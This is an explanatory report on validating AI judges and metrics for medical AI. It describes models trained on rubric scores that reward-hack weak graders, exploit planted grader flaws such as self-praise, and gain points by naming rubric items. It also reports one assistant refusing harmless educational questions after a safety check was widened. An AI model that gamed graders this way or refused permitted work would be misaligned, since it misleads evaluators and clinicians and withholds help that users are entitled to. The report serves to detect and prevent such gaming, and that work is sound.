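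Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a development process in which scores could drift away from real performance, though there is no sign of cheating. They improved their company's medical assistant, which combines several AI agents, over many versions using the 525 public conversations in HealthBench Professional. They identified the specialties with the most points to gain and gave the system extra knowledge in three of them. The final version scored 62.7 on the same 525 conversations, compared with 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Extra knowledge of eye disease should help with other eye questions, but a score on the development questions cannot show how much of the gain carries over to new ones.

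Some changes in the score had little to do with the assistant's medical ability. Giving the assistant the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised the score by 5 to 6 points, with no change to the assistant itself. In another test, the developers applied a check for drugs that are unsafe in a patient's condition to every task, instead of only to prescriptions and similar documents. The score fell by 13.8 points on 50 conversations because the assistant began refusing harmless educational questions. Narrowing the check was probably right, but the developers could not tell from the drop alone whether they were removing needless refusals or useful caution.

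### Padding and silence

Any rate with the system's own output in the denominator is easy to lower. A 40-sentence discharge note with 2 hallucinations has a rate of 5%. Adding 40 harmless sentences, such as "The patient slept well", halves the rate and leaves both errors in place. Writing less can lower it even further:

| Version of the note | Sentences | Hallucinations | Hallucination rate | Important facts missing, of 12 |
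|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1 |
| Padded | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Cut short | 10 | 0 | 0% | 8 |

The short note has a hallucination rate of zero, but the next doctor would learn almost nothing from it. If evaluators measure only omissions, a system can score perfectly by copying out the whole record. Evaluators can prevent both problems by counting harmful notes instead of sentences and by reporting hallucinations and omissions together. They should also list the necessary facts from the record before they see the note, so that the system cannot change the number of facts it has to cover.

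A similar effect appears in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because they contained more claims. For example, if each claim were 23% less likely to be wrong, an answer with 30% more claims would contain about as many errors as before. OpenAI published both figures, and the 3% is more relevant to a reader who relies on the whole answer.

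### Training on a rubric's score

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training can make a score diverge from what it is meant to measure. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It answered medical or scientific questions, and a grader model marked each answer against a rubric for that question. Training then made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

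The team compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in the training marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak grader agreed with the judges' majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions that it had not trained on. The researchers picked out the criteria that the grader now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three reference judges rejected:

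| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, most of the credit the model gained late in training was for criteria that no reference judge thought it had met. The share of false credits could have risen even if the model got no better at fooling the grader. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are false at first, and later 39 are still false but the others fall from 61 to 21, the false share rises from 39% to 65%. In either case, the training score kept rising after most of the real improvement had ended. In medicine, the false share rose similarly for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

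HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed the same course. These are the results for the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Training step | Trained with the weak grader | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The model trained with the weak grader still finished above its starting point on this benchmark, so the training score overstated a real gain. A developer who watched only the training score would have missed the peak at step 200.

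The researchers used a model to sort 53,447 false credits by cause, and three causes were about equally common. For the criterion "says that a clotting test is due in three days and explains why", examples of the three would be accepting an answer that mentions the test without the reason, inferring the test from "keep an eye on your warfarin", and giving credit for a general paragraph about blood thinners. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

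Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require outside judges. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked. A developer can use this to decide when to stop training, but a hospital usually can't get the probabilities needed to measure the gap.

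In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the grader because it is otherwise hard to know which flaw a model has exploited in such experiments. In one experiment on HealthBench, they gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. The model's score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The model exploited the planted flaw in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to discover a flaw sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. A short trial that shows no gaming is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to train on.

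### Accurate marking of an incomplete rubric

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained under the strong grader. When the three reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

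| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their points rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and longer answers make more claims that can be wrong. Rubrics also often miss planted errors, as described earlier, so answers may lose few points for these extra mistakes. On HealthBench, where avoiding faults accounts for 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether adding more penalties would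 solve the problem.

The reference judges are also models, and no doctor rated the trained models' answers. On about 3,200 medical verdicts from another set of answers, the three judges' agreement with experts (macro-F1) ranged from 79.7 to 80.9, compared with 80.2 for the strong grader and 76.3 for the weak one. Since the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the strong grader did, the strong grader may sometimes have been right when all three judges rejected its verdict.

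The judges without a rubric were told to penalise padding and count false claims, which may have put long answers at a disadvantage. Each setup also had only one training run. The results are good evidence that scores from two reasonable methods can move in opposite directions, but only doctors could establish how much worse the answers became for patients.

### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores and found a similar reversal using criteria that physicians had written. "Coverage", the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But "appropriateness", the score on its shared criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the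 physicians' criteria for that case.

The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of six pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the advice but leaves out the ambulance gets 18 of 26 points (69%), while one that only tells the patient to call an ambulance gets 8 (31%). The paper proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. If the ambulance and two pieces of advice form one group, the first answer loses its points for those two pieces and drops to 12 of 26 (46%). Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

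The experiments compared this remedy with several others, averaging three training runs for each:

| Training method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

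Shortening the answers barely helped, so length was not the main problem. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the grader read the whole rubric and give one score worked as well as ProRubric. All the rubric-trained models still did much worse than the untrained one. Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers, instead of rewarding its own, raised appropriateness to 66.3, but its scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge fell.

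These results also depend on an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians. On criteria about complex responses, however, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians. The effect varies by task. In creative and other writing, two judges that saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

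A rubric can be flawed before any training starts, particularly if a model writes it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that call for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. An AI model writes a rubric for each task, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, writes an answer meant to score as high as possible on it. The rubric fails if that answer breaks rules about what the evidence allows but still scores at least as well as an honest one.

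One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection. A model's rubric equated the lack of trials with proof of zero effect and gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". The designed answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence provided no such probability, scored 36.

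Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 especially difficult tasks, rubrics based on the rules themselves never failed, so an honest rubric was possible. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat, but their rubrics still failed on 22% to 49% of the difficult tasks.

The failure rate also depends heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores but changed the model that judged whether an answer broke the rules. The failure rate was 33% with one model, 67% with another and 76% with a third. Human checkers agreed with the original setup in 38 of 40 cases, but this doesn't settle which of the three rates is right. The study therefore shows that model-written rubrics can reward dishonest answers, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often.

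### The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

To adjust HealthBench Professional scores for length, OpenAI ran several of its models at different settings for wordiness and estimated how much the score rose as answers grew. The correction, in points, is:

adjusted score = raw score − 0.00294 × (characters in the answer − 2,000)

The length correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, so the correction lowered its score by 5.3 points, from 57.2 to about 51.8. A similar correction to the original HealthBench moved GPT-5.1 from first to last among five OpenAI models because its answers were much longer than the others'.

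The correction makes comparisons fairer by removing the average advantage of wordy models, but it leaves an incentive to add whatever a rubric rewards. Adding a 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.3 points, but if the sentence meets a criterion worth 5 of 20 points, it adds 25 points. The correction also penalizes length regardless of content, so leaving out a 150-character warning gains 0.4 points if no criterion asks for it. By the formula, an empty answer that met no criteria would score 5.9.

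Developers can also aim for the favoured length, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco's later versions had a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Shorter answers may be easier to use, but the experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that shortening alone does not make them more appropriate. The adjustment may be less accurate for other companies' models, since OpenAI estimated it from its own models.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment but gives a score of zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short it is. Brevity therefore can't offset a dangerous mistake, provided the grader notices the mistake.

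### A routine for detecting gaming

Evaluators can repeat four checks each time developers have used a metric to improve a system.

1. **Test on hidden items.** Evaluators keep some cases that developers never see, and compare the gain on these with the gain on the known ones. A rise of 10 points on known cases and 3 on hidden ones suggests that most of the gain came from tuning to particular questions. Hidden items do not reveal an answer style that fools the grader everywhere. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the false credits appeared on questions the model had never trained on. Evaluators also need to replace the hidden items regularly, because developers who repeatedly pick the version with the best hidden score are selecting for luck again.

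2. **Use a second metric that played no part in development.** It should work differently from the first, for instance by counting missing facts if the first looks for unsupported claims. If it uses an AI judge, the judge should come from another model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training grader found a smaller loss of appropriateness than an unrelated one did. Different families can still share a bias, such as the preference for model-written text in the German hospital audit. Once developers choose versions by the second metric, evaluators need a new one.

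3. **Collect fresh expert ratings after each round of optimisation.** Doctors should rate new notes from the old and new versions, under the same blinding as in the original validation. Their ratings show whether the harm rate has fallen and whether the metric's sensitivity has changed. In the example of the metric whose flags fell from 8% to 4%, doctors would need to rate about 435 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 10% to 5%. They should also read some of the notes whose scores rose most, since gaming is likely to be concentrated there.

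4. **Edit outputs without changing their meaning.** Evaluators can rephrase a note, reorder its sentences, add harmless ones or insert a claim that someone has checked it carefully. None of these should raise the score. They can run this check before any training, together with a few edits that make the note worse.

The Qwen3-4B researchers ran such edits on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. The score, out of 100, changed as follows when the grader added up the points:

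| Edit | Change in score | What a sound metric would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the answer | About +1 | Stay the same |
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | Barely change |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | Fall |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | Fall sharply |

Rephrasing an answer shows how much its score moves by chance, so the 7.3-point gain from merely naming an item is a clear warning. An answer could lose its most important advice, name one extra item and still gain about 6 points. The researchers could see this incentive in the rubric scores before training a model on them.

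## Deciding what the metric may be used for

Once evaluators know a metric's error rates, whether it is good enough for a particular use depends on who would notice its errors, and how soon. A developer who uses the metric to choose between two versions and keeps the worse one may find out when experts next rate the outputs, but if the metric is used as a filter and lets a harmful note through, the patient may be the first to find out.

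### Five uses, from least to most validation

| Use | What can go wrong | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of one system | The developer keeps the worse version | Expert ratings of outputs from both versions, to check that the metric's error rates are similar for each |
| Choosing cases for experts to read | Experts spend time on safe outputs while harmful ones go unread | Sensitivity for serious harm, estimated partly from a random sample of unflagged outputs |
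| Monitoring a system in use | Harm rises and nobody notices | Sensitivity and specificity for each patient group, with new expert labels at regular intervals |
| Blocking outputs | Harmful text reaches people without another check, or useful text never arrives | Error rates at the exact threshold, for each group and each serious type of error, plus planted errors and attempts to fool the metric |
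| Serving as the only evidence of safety | Nobody is checking, so mistakes surface only as injuries | Everything above, plus evidence that the scores predict harm to people |

This order assumes that the metric adds to existing checks. If doctors used to read every note and now read only the flagged ones, choosing cases needs almost as much validation as blocking, because no doctor reads the unflagged notes before they reach patients.

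### Counting the decisions that change

In a decision-impact analysis, evaluators replace the experts with the metric on paper and see what would have happened:

1. They write down the decision that the experts' ratings lead to, such as releasing a note or holding it back.
2. They take outputs that experts have already rated and apply the same rule to the metric's scores.
3. They count the changed decisions, keeping harmful notes released apart from safe notes held back.
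4. They estimate the cost of each kind of change in working hours, delays or injuries.
5. They repeat the count with another expert in place of the metric.

The final step shows how many decisions would change anyway, a comparison that the German hospital audit's figure for changed scores lacked.

In the hospital example from the section on correcting rates, an AI system writes 10,000 discharge notes, of which 200 are harmful, and the metric has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A doctor needs four minutes to check a note and misses 10% of harmful notes, whether or not the metric flagged them. Writing a note by hand takes 15 minutes, and to keep the example simple, handwritten notes contain no harmful errors.

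| Policy | Notes checked | Doctors' hours | Harmful notes that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every note | 10,000 | 667 | 20 |
| Check 670 random notes | 670 | 45 | 188 |
| Check the 670 flagged notes | 670 | 45 | 38 |
| Lower the threshold and check the 2,156 flagged notes | 2,156 | 144 | 24 |
| Block the 670 flagged notes and write them by hand | 0 | 168 | 20 |

(At the lower threshold, the metric's sensitivity is 98% and its specificity 80%.)

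Checking only flagged notes takes 622 fewer hours than checking every note, but it lets 18 more harmful notes through. Lowering the threshold stops about 14 of those and adds roughly 7 hours of work for each one stopped. Checking every note would stop about 4 more, adding roughly 145 hours for each. Blocking flagged notes without checking them takes almost four times as many hours as checking them, because doctors have to rewrite 490 safe notes.

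The results also depend on whether doctors and the metric miss the same harmful notes. If the 20 that doctors overlook are the same 20 that the metric misses, checking only flagged notes leaves no more undetected than checking every note. Doctors may also become less attentive because about 73% of the flags are false. If they overlooked 20% of the flagged harmful notes instead of 10%, 56 harmful notes would go undetected. The hospital can measure both effects by giving doctors a mixture of flagged and unflagged notes without telling them which are which.

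### Good average agreement but poor choices

Sometimes a system writes several drafts and an AI judge picks the best, a method called best-of-n selection. An ordinary correlation between the judge's scores and experts' scores can be a poor measure of how well this works. Suppose doctors and the judge both give high scores to all drafts about simple hospital stays and low scores to all drafts about complicated ones. Their scores will correlate well even if the judge cannot identify the safest of four drafts about the same patient.

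*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports this problem on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four answers, which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

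The judge's choices captured 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. If a random answer scored 70 on average and the best answer 80, the judge's choice would score 72.1. One reason the improvement wasn't larger is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about 67% of the time.

In a test of five judges, calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on the quality of the choices. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly captured 61% of the possible improvement on 7,000 pairs, instead of 21%. But 500 of those pairs included an obviously bad answer, and direct comparison did worse than scoring when the judge had to choose among four answers on a fixed budget.

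Answers that are obviously bad can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg included them in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers. The study covers general chat, and its reference scores are a proxy for quality, so the percentages may not apply to medical notes. A hospital that wants a judge to choose between drafts can run the same test by having doctors rate several drafts for each patient.

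### Several weighted measures with human review

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, propose combining several measures and sending doubtful cases to a person. Three of them work at the University of York and the fourth at a hospital in Bradford. Their demonstration concerns patients who are about to have an anaesthetic. One AI agent plays the anaesthetist and lists the patient's risks. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own lists. An AI judge then compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's on five measures:

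| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30% |
| Critical items, such as a potassium level that should delay surgery | 30% |
| Correct and specific statements | 20% |
| Same order of priority | 10% |
| Same recommended actions | 10% |

A weighted average alone could hide a dangerous omission. If the anaesthetist agent misses one critical item, its score on that measure can be at most 0.4. With full marks for everything else, the total could still reach 30 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 82 out of 100, which the scheme classes as medium agreement. The proposal therefore caps the total at 69 whenever a critical item is missing and sends the case to a person.

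Clegg and colleagues criticise their own demonstration. The judge's instructions don't specify how much to "penalise" inaccurate statements, and the judge may not do the arithmetic it describes. They want ordinary program code to do the calculations, so that reviewers can trace them. They also question whether specificity belongs in the score, since "low oxygen" may be enough for an anaesthetist without the exact reading. They do not report how often the system caught errors.

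The main weakness is that both agents can make the same error. Bleomycin, a cancer drug, can leave a patient's lungs permanently sensitive to the high oxygen levels used during an anaesthetic. If the anaesthetist agent and the lung specialist agent both miss it in the record, their lists may match, and then no person will review the case.

Suppose the anaesthetist agent misses a critical item in 100 cases. If the specialist agent misses 10% of these items, a person reviews the 90 cases where the agents disagree. If it misses half of them because both agents run on similar models, only 50 cases get a review. To estimate how often both agents miss the same item, evaluators can plant critical items in records and have doctors read a random sample of the cases with high agreement. If the doctors find no missed danger in 300 such cases, the true rate of missed dangers among high-agreement cases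 is probably below about 1%.

### MedJUDGE's risk tiers

MedJUDGE, a framework by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, sets requirements for AI judges in healthcare according to how directly their verdicts affect patients. These are some of them:

| Tier | Example | Experts who validate the judge | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no direct effect on patients | Summarising research papers | A panel at one site | 30% |
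| B: indirect effect, with a human check before clinical use | Checking the quality of clinical notes | Specialists from several sites | 10% |
| C: direct effect on care | Medication safety alerts | Specialists from several institutions, with replication | 5% |

The hospital's metric would probably be in tier B if doctors checked every note and in tier C if unflagged notes went out unread. In both tiers, evaluators must test a judge for critical problems such as demographic bias before it is used. Tier C also requires an outside audit of those tests.

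The error limits are easy to misuse when harm is rare. The hospital's metric misclassifies 5.1% of notes and fails the tier C limit, but a program that never flagged anything would misclassify only 2% and meet it. MedJUDGE also requires tests with known errors of different severity, which should expose such a program.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues call the limits preliminary. They derive the 30% figure from physicians' macro-F1 of up to 0.73 on HealthBench, treating the remaining 0.27 as a disagreement rate. Macro-F1 does not measure how often physicians disagree, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

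MedJUDGE deals with correlated errors more directly than the York proposal does. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong when exactly two or all three are:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

(The paper prints 5.7%.) If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the framework's formula gives:

6.1% + 0.6 × (15% − 6.1%) = 11.4%

The jury meets the tier B limit in the first calculation and fails it in the second. But the correlation of 0.6 is an assumption based on the 60% rate of shared wrong answers described earlier, which is not a correlation between errors. Evaluators should measure the correlation on expert-labelled cases, as MedJUDGE requires for tiers B and C.

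The framework also recommends using judges from different model families. This should reduce shared errors, but the earlier evidence on shared blind spots shows that it will not remove them.

### When to validate again

Error rates describe a particular judge, with particular instructions, assessing a particular system for particular users. If any of these changes, the old figures may no longer apply:

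| What changes | What may shift | What evaluators should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model or its instructions | Strictness, threshold and the types of error it misses | Score the stored expert-rated outputs again and set a new threshold |
| The system under test | Length, style and types of error | Collect expert ratings of new outputs |
| The users or patients | Languages, conditions and how common harm is | Collect ratings from experts who know the new group |
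| Medical guidelines | What counts as a correct answer | Update the rubric and have experts rate affected cases again |

Changing the judge is the easiest of these to check, because evaluators can reuse the experts' ratings. If they rewrite the judge's instructions, they should test the new version on rated outputs they had set aside.

*MeditronFO* illustrates why a new judge needs its own validation. The researchers compared OpenAI's published HealthBench scores for its model gpt-oss-120b, which GPT-4.1 had graded, with scores from two other graders:

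| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | Shared criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on criteria that many conversations share. Subtracting 6.9 points from its scores would correct the overall average but move its scores on the shared criteria further from GPT-4.1's. The two graders scored answers from separate runs of gpt-oss-120b, but this probably explains little of the gap. On both the full set and the hard conversations, Gemma-4-31B gave gpt-oss-120b higher scores at the lowest reasoning setting than GPT-4.1 gave it at the highest.

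Gemma-4-31B had also passed a reasonable validation, but its scores were not interchangeable with GPT-4.1's. On the shared criteria, its macro-F1 with physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 among physicians.

Even comparisons between two versions of a model can depend on the judge. When three judges compared a medically trained version of the model EuroLLM-9B with the original, the trained version won 34% of the time with one judge, 51% with another and 71% with the third. A developer who changed judges between tests could mistake the resulting change in win rate for progress.

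MedJUDGE recommends keeping the judge on a fixed version and repeating the full validation before any update. Between updates, evaluators regularly run the judge on a set of cases with known answers and investigate if results move by more than 5%. They also start a review if staff overrule more than 15% of its verdicts. A low override rate is less informative, because staff may have stopped checking.

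### What regulators require

Some official documents on testing AI are binding and others are advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on predetermined change control plans is advice, although Li, Akhtar and colleagues write that it mandates ongoing evaluation of AI that changes over time. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a medical device and how it will test them. Manufacturers do not have to submit a plan, but once the FDA authorises a device with one, the manufacturer must follow it or seek new authorisation. Following the plan includes using any automated metric it names as the test for a change.

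These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and whether it counts depends partly on how directly it informs care. None of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed discussed how the FDA would classify an AI judge.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and the Act sets no required level of agreement between an AI judge and experts.

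The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks, as its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. NIST's *New Report* introduces another publication, on statistical models for analysing such tests. Because NIST's advice is voluntary, hospitals that want a minimum sensitivity or regular revalidation will usually have to write it into their contracts.

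### From expert judgement to patient outcomes

A metric that predicts experts' ratings perfectly could still fail to predict what happens to patients, because people have to understand and act on an output before it can help or harm anyone.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this step with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical problems as if they were their own, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

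| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Another model playing the patient, with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model's help were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

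Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these results, and conversations with simulated patients predicted them poorly. The results show that evaluators can overlook a large part of the risk if they rate only a model's answers to complete questions. The models date from 2024 and nobody in the study was ill, so the results do not show how current chatbots affect patients' health.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the group with AI advice. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with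 the advice.

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI advice, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Better ratings therefore did not clearly improve outcomes, although a modest benefit remains possible.

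Clinicians' behaviour may be part of the reason. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 pieces of AI advice that accompanied the most serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. A score for the advice alone cannot measure how clinicians will act on it.

The trial compared groups of clinicians. It did not test whether patients were less likely to come to harm when their clinicians received higher-scoring advice. To test this, researchers would have to score individual outputs, follow the patients and account for how sick they were, because advice about sicker patients may score lower and those patients may also have worse outcomes.

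Such studies need to be large. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if each clinician treats many of them. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate of more than 100,000 patients for hospital admissions and deaths.
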